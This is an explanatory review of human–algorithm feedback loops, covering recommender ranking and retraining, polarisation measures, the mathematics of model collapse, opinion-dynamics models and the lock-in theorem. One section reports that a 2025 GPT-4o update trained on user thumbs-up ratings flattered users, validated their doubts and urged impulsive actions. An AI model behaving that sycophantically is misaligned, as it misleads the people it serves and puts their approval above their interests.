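# Feedback loops between people and algorithms: polarisation, model degradation and conformity

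## How the loop works and what its three suspected effects are

In a feedback loop between people and algorithms, a system's output changes what people do, their behaviour becomes the system's data, and the updated system influences them again. Recommender systems, which select or rank posts, products or songs for a user, usually learn from past clicks and purchases, so they create such a loop. Chatbots can create one too, because a developer may use users' ratings to adjust the underlying large language model (LLM), a model that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers suspect that these loops polarise opinion, degrade models that learn from model output, and make people more alike.

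Concern about feedback loops between people and algorithms predates most of the technology. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, trace it from Nicholas Negroponte's imagined personal newspaper, the "Daily Me", to Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001, and Eli Pariser, who wrote in 2011 of a "you loop" between user and recommender. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, proposed a field devoted to studying the loop. They argue that AI researchers treat machines as solitary agents, while complexity scientists, who study networks of many interacting parts, know little about how learning systems alter those networks. They grant that librarians and television advertising also steered people's choices, but a platform records both the suggestion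 and the response, and can retrain on that record with little or no human oversight. Several of the same researchers had already reviewed the evidence in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which sorted 144 articles by method and outcome.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a TikTok user watches a video about baking bread to the end and shares it. TikTok uses this person's views, likes and shares, along with the behaviour of other people who engaged with the same videos, to give each candidate video a score that estimates how likely this user is to interact with it. The highest-scoring videos go into the feed.

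Twitter, now X, published its own formula for such a score in 2023. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains, models first estimate the probability of each kind of engagement with a tweet. The program then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of a reaction, such as a like or a reply, and w is the weight the company gives to that reaction. X still ranked posts by a weighted combination of this kind in the feed code it released in 2026.

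The system then uses the user's reaction to update the model. *Monolith* (2022) describes how this works in a recommender system from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. One program matches each logged action with the information the system held about that request and saves the pair as a training example. A training cluster updates the model's parameters on these examples and sends the new values to the live system on a schedule, so the user's reaction to the bread video changes what they will see next.

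The loop has three links. The system's feed influences what the user watches, the user's viewing produces data, and that data alters the next version of the model.

A chatbot can go through the same cycle more slowly. ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added these marks as a reward signal for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model's answers are rated and highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A small trial had raised no alarm because the users liked the model. In its first statement,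 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This case shows the links from person to data and from data to the next system in a deployed product. Nobody learned whether the loop would have reinforced itself, because OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after its release. That was before another round of training could show whether people who had got used to flattery would reward more of it.

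LLM output can also get into later training data without going through ratings. People publish text that a chatbot wrote, and developers collect it from the web and train the next model on it. Pedreschi and colleagues call this autophagy, or self-eating, and distinguish it from the loop that runs through human feedback.

In this literature, an effect is "unintended" if no one designed for it, even if it follows from an objective that someone chose. Companies decide which reactions earn a high weight in a ranking formula and which reward signals train a chatbot, and these choices may have effects nobody wanted. In 2017, for example, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps diverted drivers from congested highways into the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, and residents could not get out of their driveways. The apps were designed to shorten each driver's journey, without accounting for the effect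 on the town. Unintended effects can also be foreseen. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a few expert testers had felt that the new version was slightly off.

### What it takes to show that a loop exists

Most studies test only one link in the loop. Stray and colleagues describe the loop for opinions through three variables: what users engage with, what the system shows them and what they think. They find some evidence for each causal link. Bots that watch one type of video are shown more of it. Political advertising and cable news shift opinions a little. People engage somewhat more with material that matches their views. These results are hard to combine because one team measures the slant of videos, another measures votes and a third measures visits to news sites. The only study they cite that models the whole loop, by researchers at DeepMind,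 is a simulation.

A rough calculation shows why the strength of each link matters. Suppose a one-unit shift in what a person sees moves their views by half a unit, a one-unit shift in views moves their clicks by half a unit, and a one-unit shift in clicks moves their next feed by half a unit. One full turn of the loop returns 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 of the original shift, and the next returns 0.016. However long the loop runs, all the turns together add only about 14 per cent to the effect of the first exposure, so the loop hardly matters even though all three links are real. If each link passed on the whole shift, every turn would add another full unit until something else intervened. Something usually would. Stray and colleagues point to rules that force variety into a feed, the limited hours people can spend on it, and the influence of friends, family and other sources of information.

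A claim about the loop therefore needs evidence for all three links, measured in compatible ways, and evidence that the effect grows or persists over rounds. Predictive policing is an example of a growing effect. Ensign and colleagues, whose work Pedreschi and colleagues summarise, simulated a program that sends officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers discover crime where they patrol, their reports return to the program as data, and the program sends them back to the same districts. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembled the historical one.

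To observe something similar on a real platform, researchers would need to know at every round what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. The datasets available to outsiders typically contain only the users' choices, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain.

### Polarisation, model degradation and conformity

Polarisation can mean any of three things. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. If a survey asks for ratings from 0 to 100, someone who gives their own party 80 and its rival 30 has a gap of 50. Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups in their positions on issues such as tax or immigration. Audience polarisation is the distance between groups in the political slant of what they read or click, whatever they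 believe. The three can change independently. The Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, found that ideological polarisation had declined in many countries over the long run while affective polarisation had risen in some. If an experiment alters a feed and changes only what people click, it is evidence of an effect on audiences, but not on opinion or hostility.

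"Echo chamber" and "filter bubble" also describe what reaches people, not what they think. The Reuters Institute, following Jamieson and Cappella, defines an echo chamber as an enclosed media space that can both magnify messages and insulate them from rebuttal. People may build one for themselves. A filter bubble is an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without the person inside actively choosing it, chiefly through personalisation, which means showing people different output based on their past behaviour. Data from one platform cannot establish either condition, since someone who sees only partisan posts on Twitter may watch the BBC in the evening. In practice, usage is much looser. The definitions of a filter bubble that Stray and colleagues collected include a fall in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time, the average slant of the videos YouTube recommends, and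 the number of visits to news sites of the opposite slant.

Model degradation affects the system rather than its users. The most studied form is model collapse, in which models lose quality or variety as successive generations train on earlier models' output. Training data generated by a model is called synthetic data. Definitions of collapse also vary across the studies gathered by Pappalardo and colleagues. Shumailov and colleagues look for models that overestimate the probability of likely events and underestimate that of unlikely ones. Alemohammad and colleagues look for falling precision, and Guo and colleagues for a loss of variety in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. A model could meet one of these definitions and not another. The outcome also depends heavily on whether each generation's output replaces the earlier data or adds to it. GPT-4o's turn to flattery does not count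 as collapse under any of these definitions, because it came from a single bad update driven by human ratings.

Conformity, which many papers call homogenisation, means that people's choices, texts or views become more alike across a population. It can coexist with polarisation. If the members of each party converge on the party line, they become more alike while the parties move apart.

Popularity concentration, by contrast, is a property of items, and it rises when a few songs or products take a larger share of all plays or sales. One bulk buyer can concentrate sales without making any two customers more similar, and customers who all buy the same hundred products in equal amounts have identical purchases even though no product outsells another. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) measured concentration and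 similarity separately in simulations based on Amazon purchases. The loop concentrated demand on a few popular items, but buyers' purchase profiles became more similar only under some of the recommenders.

### Measuring diversity and the size of effects

Individual diversity is how varied one person's choices are. Collective diversity is how varied the choices of the whole population are. Four people who buy books can gain the one and lose the other:

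| | Before recommendations | After recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | crime, history | crime, travel, science |
| Ben | poetry, travel | crime, travel, science |
| Cleo | science, cookery | crime, travel, science |
| Dan | romance, gardening | crime, travel, science |
| Kinds bought by each person | 2 | 3 |
| Kinds bought by the group | 8 | 3 |

Every reader's taste has broadened, but five kinds of book have lost all their buyers. A study that followed only Ada would show her taste broadening but miss this loss. *Social Physics* (2026) calls this pattern the "diversity paradox". Researchers still dispute whether recommenders widen or narrow choice. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and Ferragina, 2026) found that even individual diversity fell over time in simulations.

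The Gini coefficient measures concentration. It is the average difference in sales over all pairs of items, including each item paired with itself, divided by twice the average sales per item. It ranges from 0, when all items sell equally, towards 1, when nearly all sales fall on a few. Suppose each of the four people buys six books a year and spreads them evenly over their kinds. Before the recommendations, each of the eight kinds sells three copies and the coefficient is 0. Afterwards, three kinds sell eight copies each, five sell none, and the coefficient is 0.625. The result depends heavily on which items the researcher counts. If the researcher leaves out the five kinds that no longer sell, the coefficient drops back to 0, even though sales have become more concentrated.

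Researchers often report the effects of experiments on people in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around the average, and dividing an effect by it makes studies that use different scales comparable. If ratings of the opposing party have a standard deviation of 20 points, a treatment that raises the average rating by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that moves the average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of the untreated group. A single shift of this size is small, but it would matter a good deal if each round of a loop added another.

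### The kinds of evidence

Pappalardo and colleagues classify studies by whether the data come from real behaviour or from simulation, and by whether the researchers compared groups under different recommendations or observed a single condition. They also sort the outcomes by level: the individual user, the item, the model, or the system as a whole. Of the 144 articles, 53 concern social media, and most of those are observational. For generative AI they found only simulations, which in their classification include experiments that retrain real models on their own output. These simulations covered only model collapse and the diversity of recommended items. They found no studies of model collapse in the recommenders used by shops, social media or navigation services.

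Each method covers a different part of the loop. Theory and simulation can follow all three links through many rounds, but their results depend on what the researcher assumes about people. Training experiments retrain real models over several generations, usually without human participants. Laboratory experiments can include people, but only for a short time and on artificial tasks. Audits and usage records cover deployed systems at full scale, but it is hard to separate what the algorithm did from what users wanted anyway.

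Field experiments, which randomly assign real users to different feeds, give the strongest evidence of how the system affects people. But if the platform trains one model on the clicks of both groups, any slow effect of the loop reaches both, so it won't show up as a difference between them.

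## The mathematics of models trained on their own output

Part of the feedback loop can run without people reacting to a model's output. A developer trains a model, samples text or images from it, and trains the next model on those samples. Most of the mathematics of model collapse deals with repeated rounds of this process. Unless the developer keeps or adds real data, the original data reaches each later model only through its predecessors' samples, so later models cannot recover a detail that one generation loses.

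### Three sources of error

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes the loss to three sources of error. The main one is finite samples. A limited training set over-represents some things by chance and leaves others out, and only unlimited data would remove this error. The second is the model's limited capacity. If the data have two peaks and the model can represent only one, it will place that peak somewhere between them, however much data it gets. The third is imperfect training, because the optimisation method or the objective may lead to a worse fit than the model could achieve. These errors usually build up over the generations, though they sometimes offset each other.

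Finite samples alone can destroy information, and rare cases are lost first. Suppose each model copies the word frequencies in its training data perfectly, with no capacity or training errors. One word accounts for a thousandth of the text, and each generation trains on 1,000 words sampled from the previous model. The chance that a sample misses the word is (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it. A word that makes up a tenth of the text has practically no chance of being missed in a single generation.

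The frequencies of the surviving words keep drifting at random until only one word remains. The chance that a given word is the last one equals its original frequency, so the rare word has one chance in a thousand. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

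Early and late collapse can be many generations apart. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that, in this word model, the number of generations before a single outcome remains grows with the size of the training set. Public text amounts to roughly a quadrillion tokens, the words and word fragments that LLMs process. Taken at face value, the model implies that developers could train trillions of LLMs before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a larger training set doesn't protect the rarest cases. A phrase expected to occur once per training set has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the first round, whether the set holds a thousand phrases or a trillion.

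### A bell curve that learns from itself

Researchers often study collapse with a Gaussian, or bell curve, because its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) describe it completely. In this example, the real data have mean 0 and variance 1. Each generation draws n = 100 numbers from the previous curve and uses their mean and variance to define the next one. This is the "replace" regime, in which each generation is trained only on the previous model's output.

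The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance adds up the squared distances from the sample mean and divides by n. The sample mean lies closer to its own sample than the true mean does, so the estimate comes out too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n = 0.99. The expected variance after t generations is therefore

E[σ²ₜ] = 0.99ᵗ

which is 0.37 after 100 generations and less than 0.01 after 500.

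Dividing by n − 1 corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but the typical variance still shrinks. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. With n = 100, the median variance after 100 generations is about 0.36, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the bias adds to this shrinkage and the median falls to about 0.13.

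Simulations in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) agree with this calculation. The paper reports 10,000 runs of a slightly simpler case, with n = 100 and a known mean. The variance had fallen below 0.05 in about 10 per cent of runs after 100 generations and in over 70 per cent after 500. The same reasoning predicts 8 and 74 per cent. In one run the variance rose above 10,000.

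The mean also drifts. The average of n = 100 draws differs from the curve's mean by an error with variance σ²/n. With the unbiased estimate of the variance, this adds an average of 1/100 per generation to the mean's squared error, so after 100 generations the expected squared error is 1, equal to the variance of the original data. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the steps get smaller as the curve narrows, so the expected squared error is 0.63 after 100 generations and never exceeds 1.

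One generation of training on synthetic data can also improve a model. Xu and colleagues derive the probability that a model trained on synthetic data beats the one trained on real data. After one extra generation with the same sample size, the new estimate of the mean has a 35 per cent chance of being closer to the true mean than the estimate from real data.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that, with unbiased estimates and a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared Wasserstein distance from the original data grows without limit. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. For two bell curves, its square is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

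Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean wanders, and that the shrinking variance contributes little. Their formula wrongly has the contribution of the standard deviations going to zero, when its expected value approaches 2, but their conclusion holds because that contribution is bounded either way.

*Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in almost every run the mean's drift settles at a finite distance, because the curve narrows so fast that the mean soon stops moving. The average distance over all runs still grows, because a shrinking share of runs drifts further and further.

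### Keeping the earlier data

In the "accumulate" regime, each generation's output is added to all earlier data, including the real data. The k-th model then learns from kn numbers, of which only n are new. The new batch moves the mean by only 1/k of the batch's own sampling error, so the variance of the step is 1/(k²n) instead of 1/n. If the curve's variance stays near 1, the mean's total squared error after any number of generations is at most

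(1/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6)/n ≈ 0.0164

The first model, trained only on real data, already has an error of 0.01, so endless retraining adds less than two thirds of that.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, calculated the exact limit, allowing for the slight fall in variance. The mean's squared error approaches 1 − sin(π/√n)/(π/√n), which for n = 100 is also 0.0164 to four decimal places. The expected variance settles at about 0.98. By the hundredth model only 1 per cent of the training data is real, but the error has almost stopped growing because each new batch is such a small share of the total.

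Linear regression shows the same contrast. Here the model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of d features, and each generation learns its weights from T examples. The previous model supplies the outcomes, with random noise of variance σ² added. Under replace, according to *Context Collapse*, the expected extra error after g generations is

gσ²d/(T − d − 1)

With 10 features and 111 examples, each generation adds a tenth of the noise variance to the error, so a hundred generations add ten times that variance. Unlike the width of the bell curve, the noise never shrinks, so the weights keep moving. With three or more features, they drift away without limit in almost every run. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that when data accumulates across generations, the error stays below a fixed bound however many generations follow.

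Under accumulation, the cost of training grows with the amount of data. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tried a compromise in which developers keep all the data but train each model on a random sample of fixed size. Errors were higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replace, and they usually levelled off. As of 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no theorem for this case.

Accumulating data doesn't guarantee a bounded error for every kind of model either. Kernel density estimation builds a distribution by placing a small bump on each data point. Kazdan and colleagues report that the error of its simplest form can grow without limit, though extremely slowly, even when all data are kept.

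### Conditions for avoiding collapse

Developers who discard old data can still limit the damage by generating more each time. When the variance is known, each generation adds one over its sample size to the mean's squared error. With 100 samples per generation, the total after a hundred generations is 1. If the sample instead grows in step with the generation number, to 200, 300 and so on, the total is only 0.05, but it still grows without limit because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Xu and colleagues prove that samples must grow faster than this to prevent collapse. Doubling the sample each time, for example, keeps the error below 0.02.

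The result assumes that errors point in random directions and partly cancel. In an example where every fit is off in the same direction, the sample has to grow faster than the square of the generation number to prevent collapse. A model with a consistent bias therefore collapses more easily than one whose errors are random.

Fresh real data also help. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures. Each generation trains on a mix of new real data, in a fixed share α, and the current model's output. If each generation's own error is small, the weight of an error made m generations ago is proportional to (1 − α)²ᵐ. When α is 10 per cent, an error from ten generations back retains about 12 per cent of its weight, and when α is 50 per cent, it retains less than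 a millionth. Each generation adds new error, so the model stays near the real data without matching them exactly. The number of samples needed to keep each error small may grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

Earlier guarantees had tighter conditions. Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining on a mixture of real and model-generated data is stable if the first model is already close to the real data and the share of real data is large enough. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The proof also assumes that each model's training starts from its predecessor's parameters, and they say no leading developer trains models this way.

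Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied a broad class of models, not only Gaussians, fitted by maximum likelihood on accumulated data. They assume regularity conditions that are standard in proofs that maximum likelihood works. Roughly, the fit must respond smoothly to changes in the parameters, and enough data must single out the right values. Under these conditions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, though for a given sample size the guarantee covers only a limited number of generations. Without these conditions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, even when the original data remain in the training set.

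Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, removed that limit for Gaussians. Each new batch mixes real and generated data that nobody can tell apart, and the model trains on all the data collected so far. The real share of each new batch, multiplied by that batch's share of the whole pool, gives one term per generation. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if the sum of these terms over all generations is infinite.

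With batches of equal size, the t-th batch makes up about 1/t of the pool. If 1 per cent of every batch is real, the sum is roughly 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, so the model eventually recovers the true distribution. This still happens if the real share shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, but not if it shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. If no real data arrive after the first batch, the mean's squared error stays between 1/n and 2/n, a range that contains the 0.0164 calculated above.

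With purely real data, doubling the data halves the squared error. Turgeman and Tirer show that when 90 per cent of each batch is generated, the data must grow 32-fold to halve the error, and at 99 per cent they must grow about 10¹⁵-fold. The slowdown begins when more than half of each batch is generated. Below that level, generated data make the error larger but don't change how fast it falls as data are added.

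An outside verifier, such as a person or a better model, can also supply information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that retraining on synthetic data need not cause collapse if such a verifier filters the data. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models check their own output when real data are scarce.

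### The dispute over definitions

Whether any of these processes counts as model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight:

- a catastrophic rise in error on real data
- any rise in that error
- a rise without limit
- variance that shrinks towards zero
- a change in how much additional data improve the model
- the loss or blurring of distinct groups in the data
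- the loss of rare cases
- the appearance of output that the real data would never contain

Many of the papers never stated a definition, and some switched between several.

The table shows how much this matters by applying three of the definitions to the examples above. Here "error" means the average error over many runs.

| Process | Any rise in error | Error grows without limit | Variance shrinks to zero |
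|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, replace, dividing by n | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gaussian, replace, dividing by n − 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian, accumulate | Yes | No | No |
| Linear regression, replace | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |

In the first two rows, whether the error is bounded depends on dividing by 100 or by 99, but a typical run narrows towards a point in both cases. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that averages over many runs are a poor guide. An LLM developer goes through the sequence of generations only once, so the probable outcome of that one sequence is what matters.

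Researchers also disagree about whether accumulating data without adding new real data avoids collapse. Kazdan and colleagues say that it does, because the error stays bounded. It fails the standard used by Turgeman and Tirer, who require the estimates to converge to the truth.

Researchers have disagreed over experiments in the same way. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face-image generator in a loop. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, which they called collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulating data had prevented collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

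The claim that tiny amounts of synthetic data are harmful also depends on the definition. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that in regression, even if only 0.1 per cent of the data are synthetic, adding more data of the same mixture can stop improving the model. They call this strong model collapse. Their synthetic data come from a fixed, flawed source. If one estimates an average and a thousandth of the data come from a source that is off by 1, the estimate will be off by about 0.001 however much data one collects, an error that may be too small to matter. In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, by contrast, the source of the synthetic data improves as the model does.

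The dispute is still open. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of collapse. Xie and Hu's review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. That is true for the Gaussian when the sample size is fixed, but not when it grows fast enough.

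### From bell curves to language models

The loss of rare cases applies most directly to LLMs, because they also sample from a finite list of tokens. According to Xie and Hu, theoretical work on language models finds that a loop with no real data ends on a single outcome, as in the word example. If some real data enter each round, the loop stays stable as long as the synthetic share remains below a bound that depends on the task. In *A Theoretical Perspective*, Fu and colleagues (2025) analysed transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, that learn a task from examples in the prompt. They found that a constant share of real data was enough for convergence in this setting too. Kazdan and colleagues also found the contrast between replacing and accumulating data when they fine-tuned real language models.

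The speed of collapse in the Gaussian example does not apply to large models. With n independent examples per generation, the typical variance of a bell curve takes about n generations to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value, so with a trillion examples it would take about a trillion generations. If a large model deteriorates within ten, shrinking variance from finite samples cannot be the reason. Limited capacity and imperfect training are more likely causes. The Gaussian example leaves both out, because a bell curve can fit bell-shaped data exactly.

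A bell curve also has only one peak, so it cannot represent some of the ways in which diversity disappears. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that an image model's output gathered into many tight clusters while its overall spread stayed fairly stable, so measuring only the variance would have missed most of the loss.

Another difference is that users rarely sample from an LLM exactly as it was trained. They often lower the "temperature", which makes likely words even likelier. For a bell curve, a temperature of 0.9 multiplies the variance by 0.9. Under replace, this alone would cut the variance to 35 per cent in ten generations, and larger samples would not prevent it. LLMs apply the temperature to each token separately, so this figure does not apply to them, but low temperatures still reduce variety. Xie and Hu warn that they remove rare cases from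 the text that becomes the next training set.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error is unlikely for future LLMs, because developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. They still expect models to lose some rare cases, though they cannot say how many or how quickly, and note that the harm often falls on minority groups. Their forecast covers pre-training, the initial stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and they concede that the results may differ at other stages.

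Nearly all of these theorems also leave out the people in the loop. The regression model in *Context Collapse*, for instance, assumes that users keep asking the same kinds of question whatever answers they get. Real users choose which outputs to publish, and this matters even if their tastes never change. If a model's outputs follow a bell curve and people post only the half closest to the centre, the variance of what they post is 14 per cent of the original, whether the model produced a hundred outputs or a million. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated selection by a fixed preference and found that keeping all earlier data slowed the fall in variance but did not stop it.

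## Mathematical models of opinion and choice under feedback

To include people in the feedback loop, a modeller has to assume how they react to what the system shows them. Many models represent an opinion as a number that moves, in each round, part of the way towards the opinions the person encounters. Even this simple rule can lead to polarisation, conformity or both, depending on what the system shows each person.

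### Two groups and four feeds

In a hypothetical example, two groups of equal size hold mean opinions of +1 and −1, with some spread within each group. In every round, each person's opinion moves 10 per cent of the way towards what the system shows them. The system then uses the new opinions to determine what to show next.

If everyone sees the overall average, which is 0, every opinion shrinks to 90 per cent of its value in each round. After ten rounds the gap between the groups is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of what it was. If each group instead sees its own mean exaggerated by 20 per cent, a group with mean m moves to

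0.9m + 0.1 × 1.2m = 1.02m

The groups then polarise, and the gap between them grows by 2 per cent per round, or about 22 per cent over ten rounds. But the members of each group all move towards the same target, so the spread inside the group still falls to about 35 per cent of its starting value.

| What each person sees | Gap after ten rounds (2 at the start) | Spread inside each group |
|---|---|---|
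| The overall average | 0.70 | 35% of the original |
| Their own group's mean | 2.00 | 35% |
| Their own group's mean, exaggerated by 20% | 2.44 | 35% |
| Their own opinion, exaggerated by 20% | 2.44 | 122% |

In the last row, full personalisation drives the groups apart without making anyone more alike.

Feedback makes little difference at first. If the system calculated the exaggerated means once and kept showing +1.2 and −1.2, the gap would reach 2.26 after ten rounds and could never exceed 2.4. With feedback, it would reach 14.5 after a hundred rounds. Real opinions don't keep moving apart like that, perhaps partly because people are attached to their original views. If each person also moves 10 per cent of the way back to their starting opinion in every round, the gap under exaggeration settles at 2.5.

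These variations correspond to classical models, which *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) summarises. In the DeGroot model, people average their neighbours' opinions until they all agree. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they also keep giving weight to their initial opinions. In bounded-confidence models, they ignore views too far from their own, so several clusters of opinion can persist. If people in the example ignored anything more than half a point from their own opinion, showing them the overall average would move hardly anyone.

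The exaggeration drives the groups apart. According to *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012), repeated averaging always leaves opinions less divergent than at the start, however strongly people prefer the company of their own side. Polarisation also needs an outward push, which can come from the system or from users who readily accept evidence that confirms their views and look for flaws in the rest. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) explains that people with this bias can polarise when they mix mostly with the like-minded. Showing that a recommender serves people material they agree with is therefore not enough to show that it polarises them. Researchers could test for a push from the system by checking whether the feed is more extreme than the user's own past choices.

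In the example, the percentages do not depend on the starting opinions, but in the recommender loop that Davidson and Ye (2025) simulated, some starting distributions of opinion were more prone to polarise than others. Individual opinions can also change a great deal while the population looks unchanged. If one person goes from +1 to −1 and another goes from −1 to +1, the average and the spread stay the same. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) found that the recommender in its model strongly affected individual opinions but left the overall distribution unchanged. A survey of different people each year would miss such an effect.

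### Writers who share a model

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, asked the same question about writing style. In their model, each writer ends up with a mixture of their preferred style and the LLM's. Suppose one writer prefers to use a semicolon in 10 per cent of sentences and another in 30 per cent, and the LLM's style makes up three quarters of each mixture. If the LLM always uses semicolons in 60 per cent of sentences, the writers end up at 47.5 and 52.5 per cent. If its developer keeps retraining it on both writers' texts, they end up at 17.5 and 22.5 per cent.

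Retraining changes the norm on which the writers converge, but they end up 5 points apart with or without it. They converge because they share one model. If each writer had a model trained only on their own texts, they would stay at 10 and 30 per cent. Personalisation pushed people apart in the two-group example, but here it preserves variety because the personal models copy each user without exaggerating.

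All of this follows from the assumed mixture. Researchers would have to measure the LLM's share of that mixture and whether writers keep any preferred style after years of assistance.

### The lock-in theorem

In the models above, people change their opinions but never become surer of them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, added confidence. In their model, N agents estimate an unknown number. Each agent takes a noisy measurement in every round and also sees other agents' current beliefs. It combines all of this in proportion to precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The precision that an agent reports is

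own precision + the sum of w × (each other agent's reported precision)

The weights w form the "trust matrix". A weight of 0 means the agent ignores the other's belief, 1 means it counts the other's stated precision in full, and 0.1 means it counts a tenth of that precision.

The main example has one AI and N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's belief the weight λ₁, each person gives the AI's belief the weight λ₂, and the people do not talk to each other. Suppose Maria takes a measurement and tells the AI what she believes, and the AI includes her belief in its answer. Maria treats that answer as independent evidence and grows more confident, although it partly reflects her own measurement. When she reports her new confidence, the AI passes it on to everyone, and the same evidence is counted again.

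On each round trip, the AI adds up N − 1 reports with weight λ₁, and each person then gives the total a weight of λ₂. A precision of q therefore returns as

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ × q

If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, confidence grows exponentially. Real measurements add only a constant amount of precision per round, so new evidence soon has almost no effect and the belief stays roughly where the early measurements put it. If the product is 1 or less, beliefs converge to the truth.

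With N = 101 and both trust values at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. If both values are 0.11, each round trip multiplies confidence by 1.21, so twenty multiply it by about 45. At 0.09 the factor is 0.81, and the feedback dies out. If the AI only pools people's reports, each person's confidence then levels off at about 5.3 times what their own measurements justify. This is not excessive, because the AI's answer includes evidence from a hundred people.

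Qiu and colleagues conclude that above the threshold the group is certain to lock in a false belief, where "false" means only "not exactly true". (The theorem as printed refers to each agent's private average, which always converges to the truth, but the proof concerns the combined belief.) The theorem doesn't specify the size of the error, which can be tiny. With trust at 0.11 and an AI that only pools reports, the final error is typically about 2 per cent of the standard deviation of a single measurement, because a hundred independent errors largely cancel out before the belief locks in. Lock-in would do more harm if the early errors were shared, for example because everyone had read the same mistaken article, but the theorem assumes that they are independent.

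The threshold also depends on people failing to realise that the AI has learned from them. Someone who knew this would give its answer less weight. In the worked case, if the AI's trust in people stays at 0.1, any λ₂ below 0.1 prevents lock-in.

Group size is a bigger problem. If both trust values stay at 0.1 as the number of users rises to a million, the product reaches 10,000 and lock-in looks inevitable. But an AI that averages its users' confidence, instead of adding it up, gives each of them a weight of 1/(N − 1). The product is then λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that a poll of 5 million people may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

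In the model, lock-in can happen even when the AI has evidence of its own. In Qiu and colleagues' general equations, the AI takes measurements too, but the threshold for lock-in stays the same because these measurements also add only a constant amount of precision per round. This result does not cover evidence that settles a question outright, such as a computer-checked proof, because the model contains only noisy measurements. Qiu and colleagues do list fact-checking and abilities that LLMs acquire independently of humans among the forces that work against lock-in.

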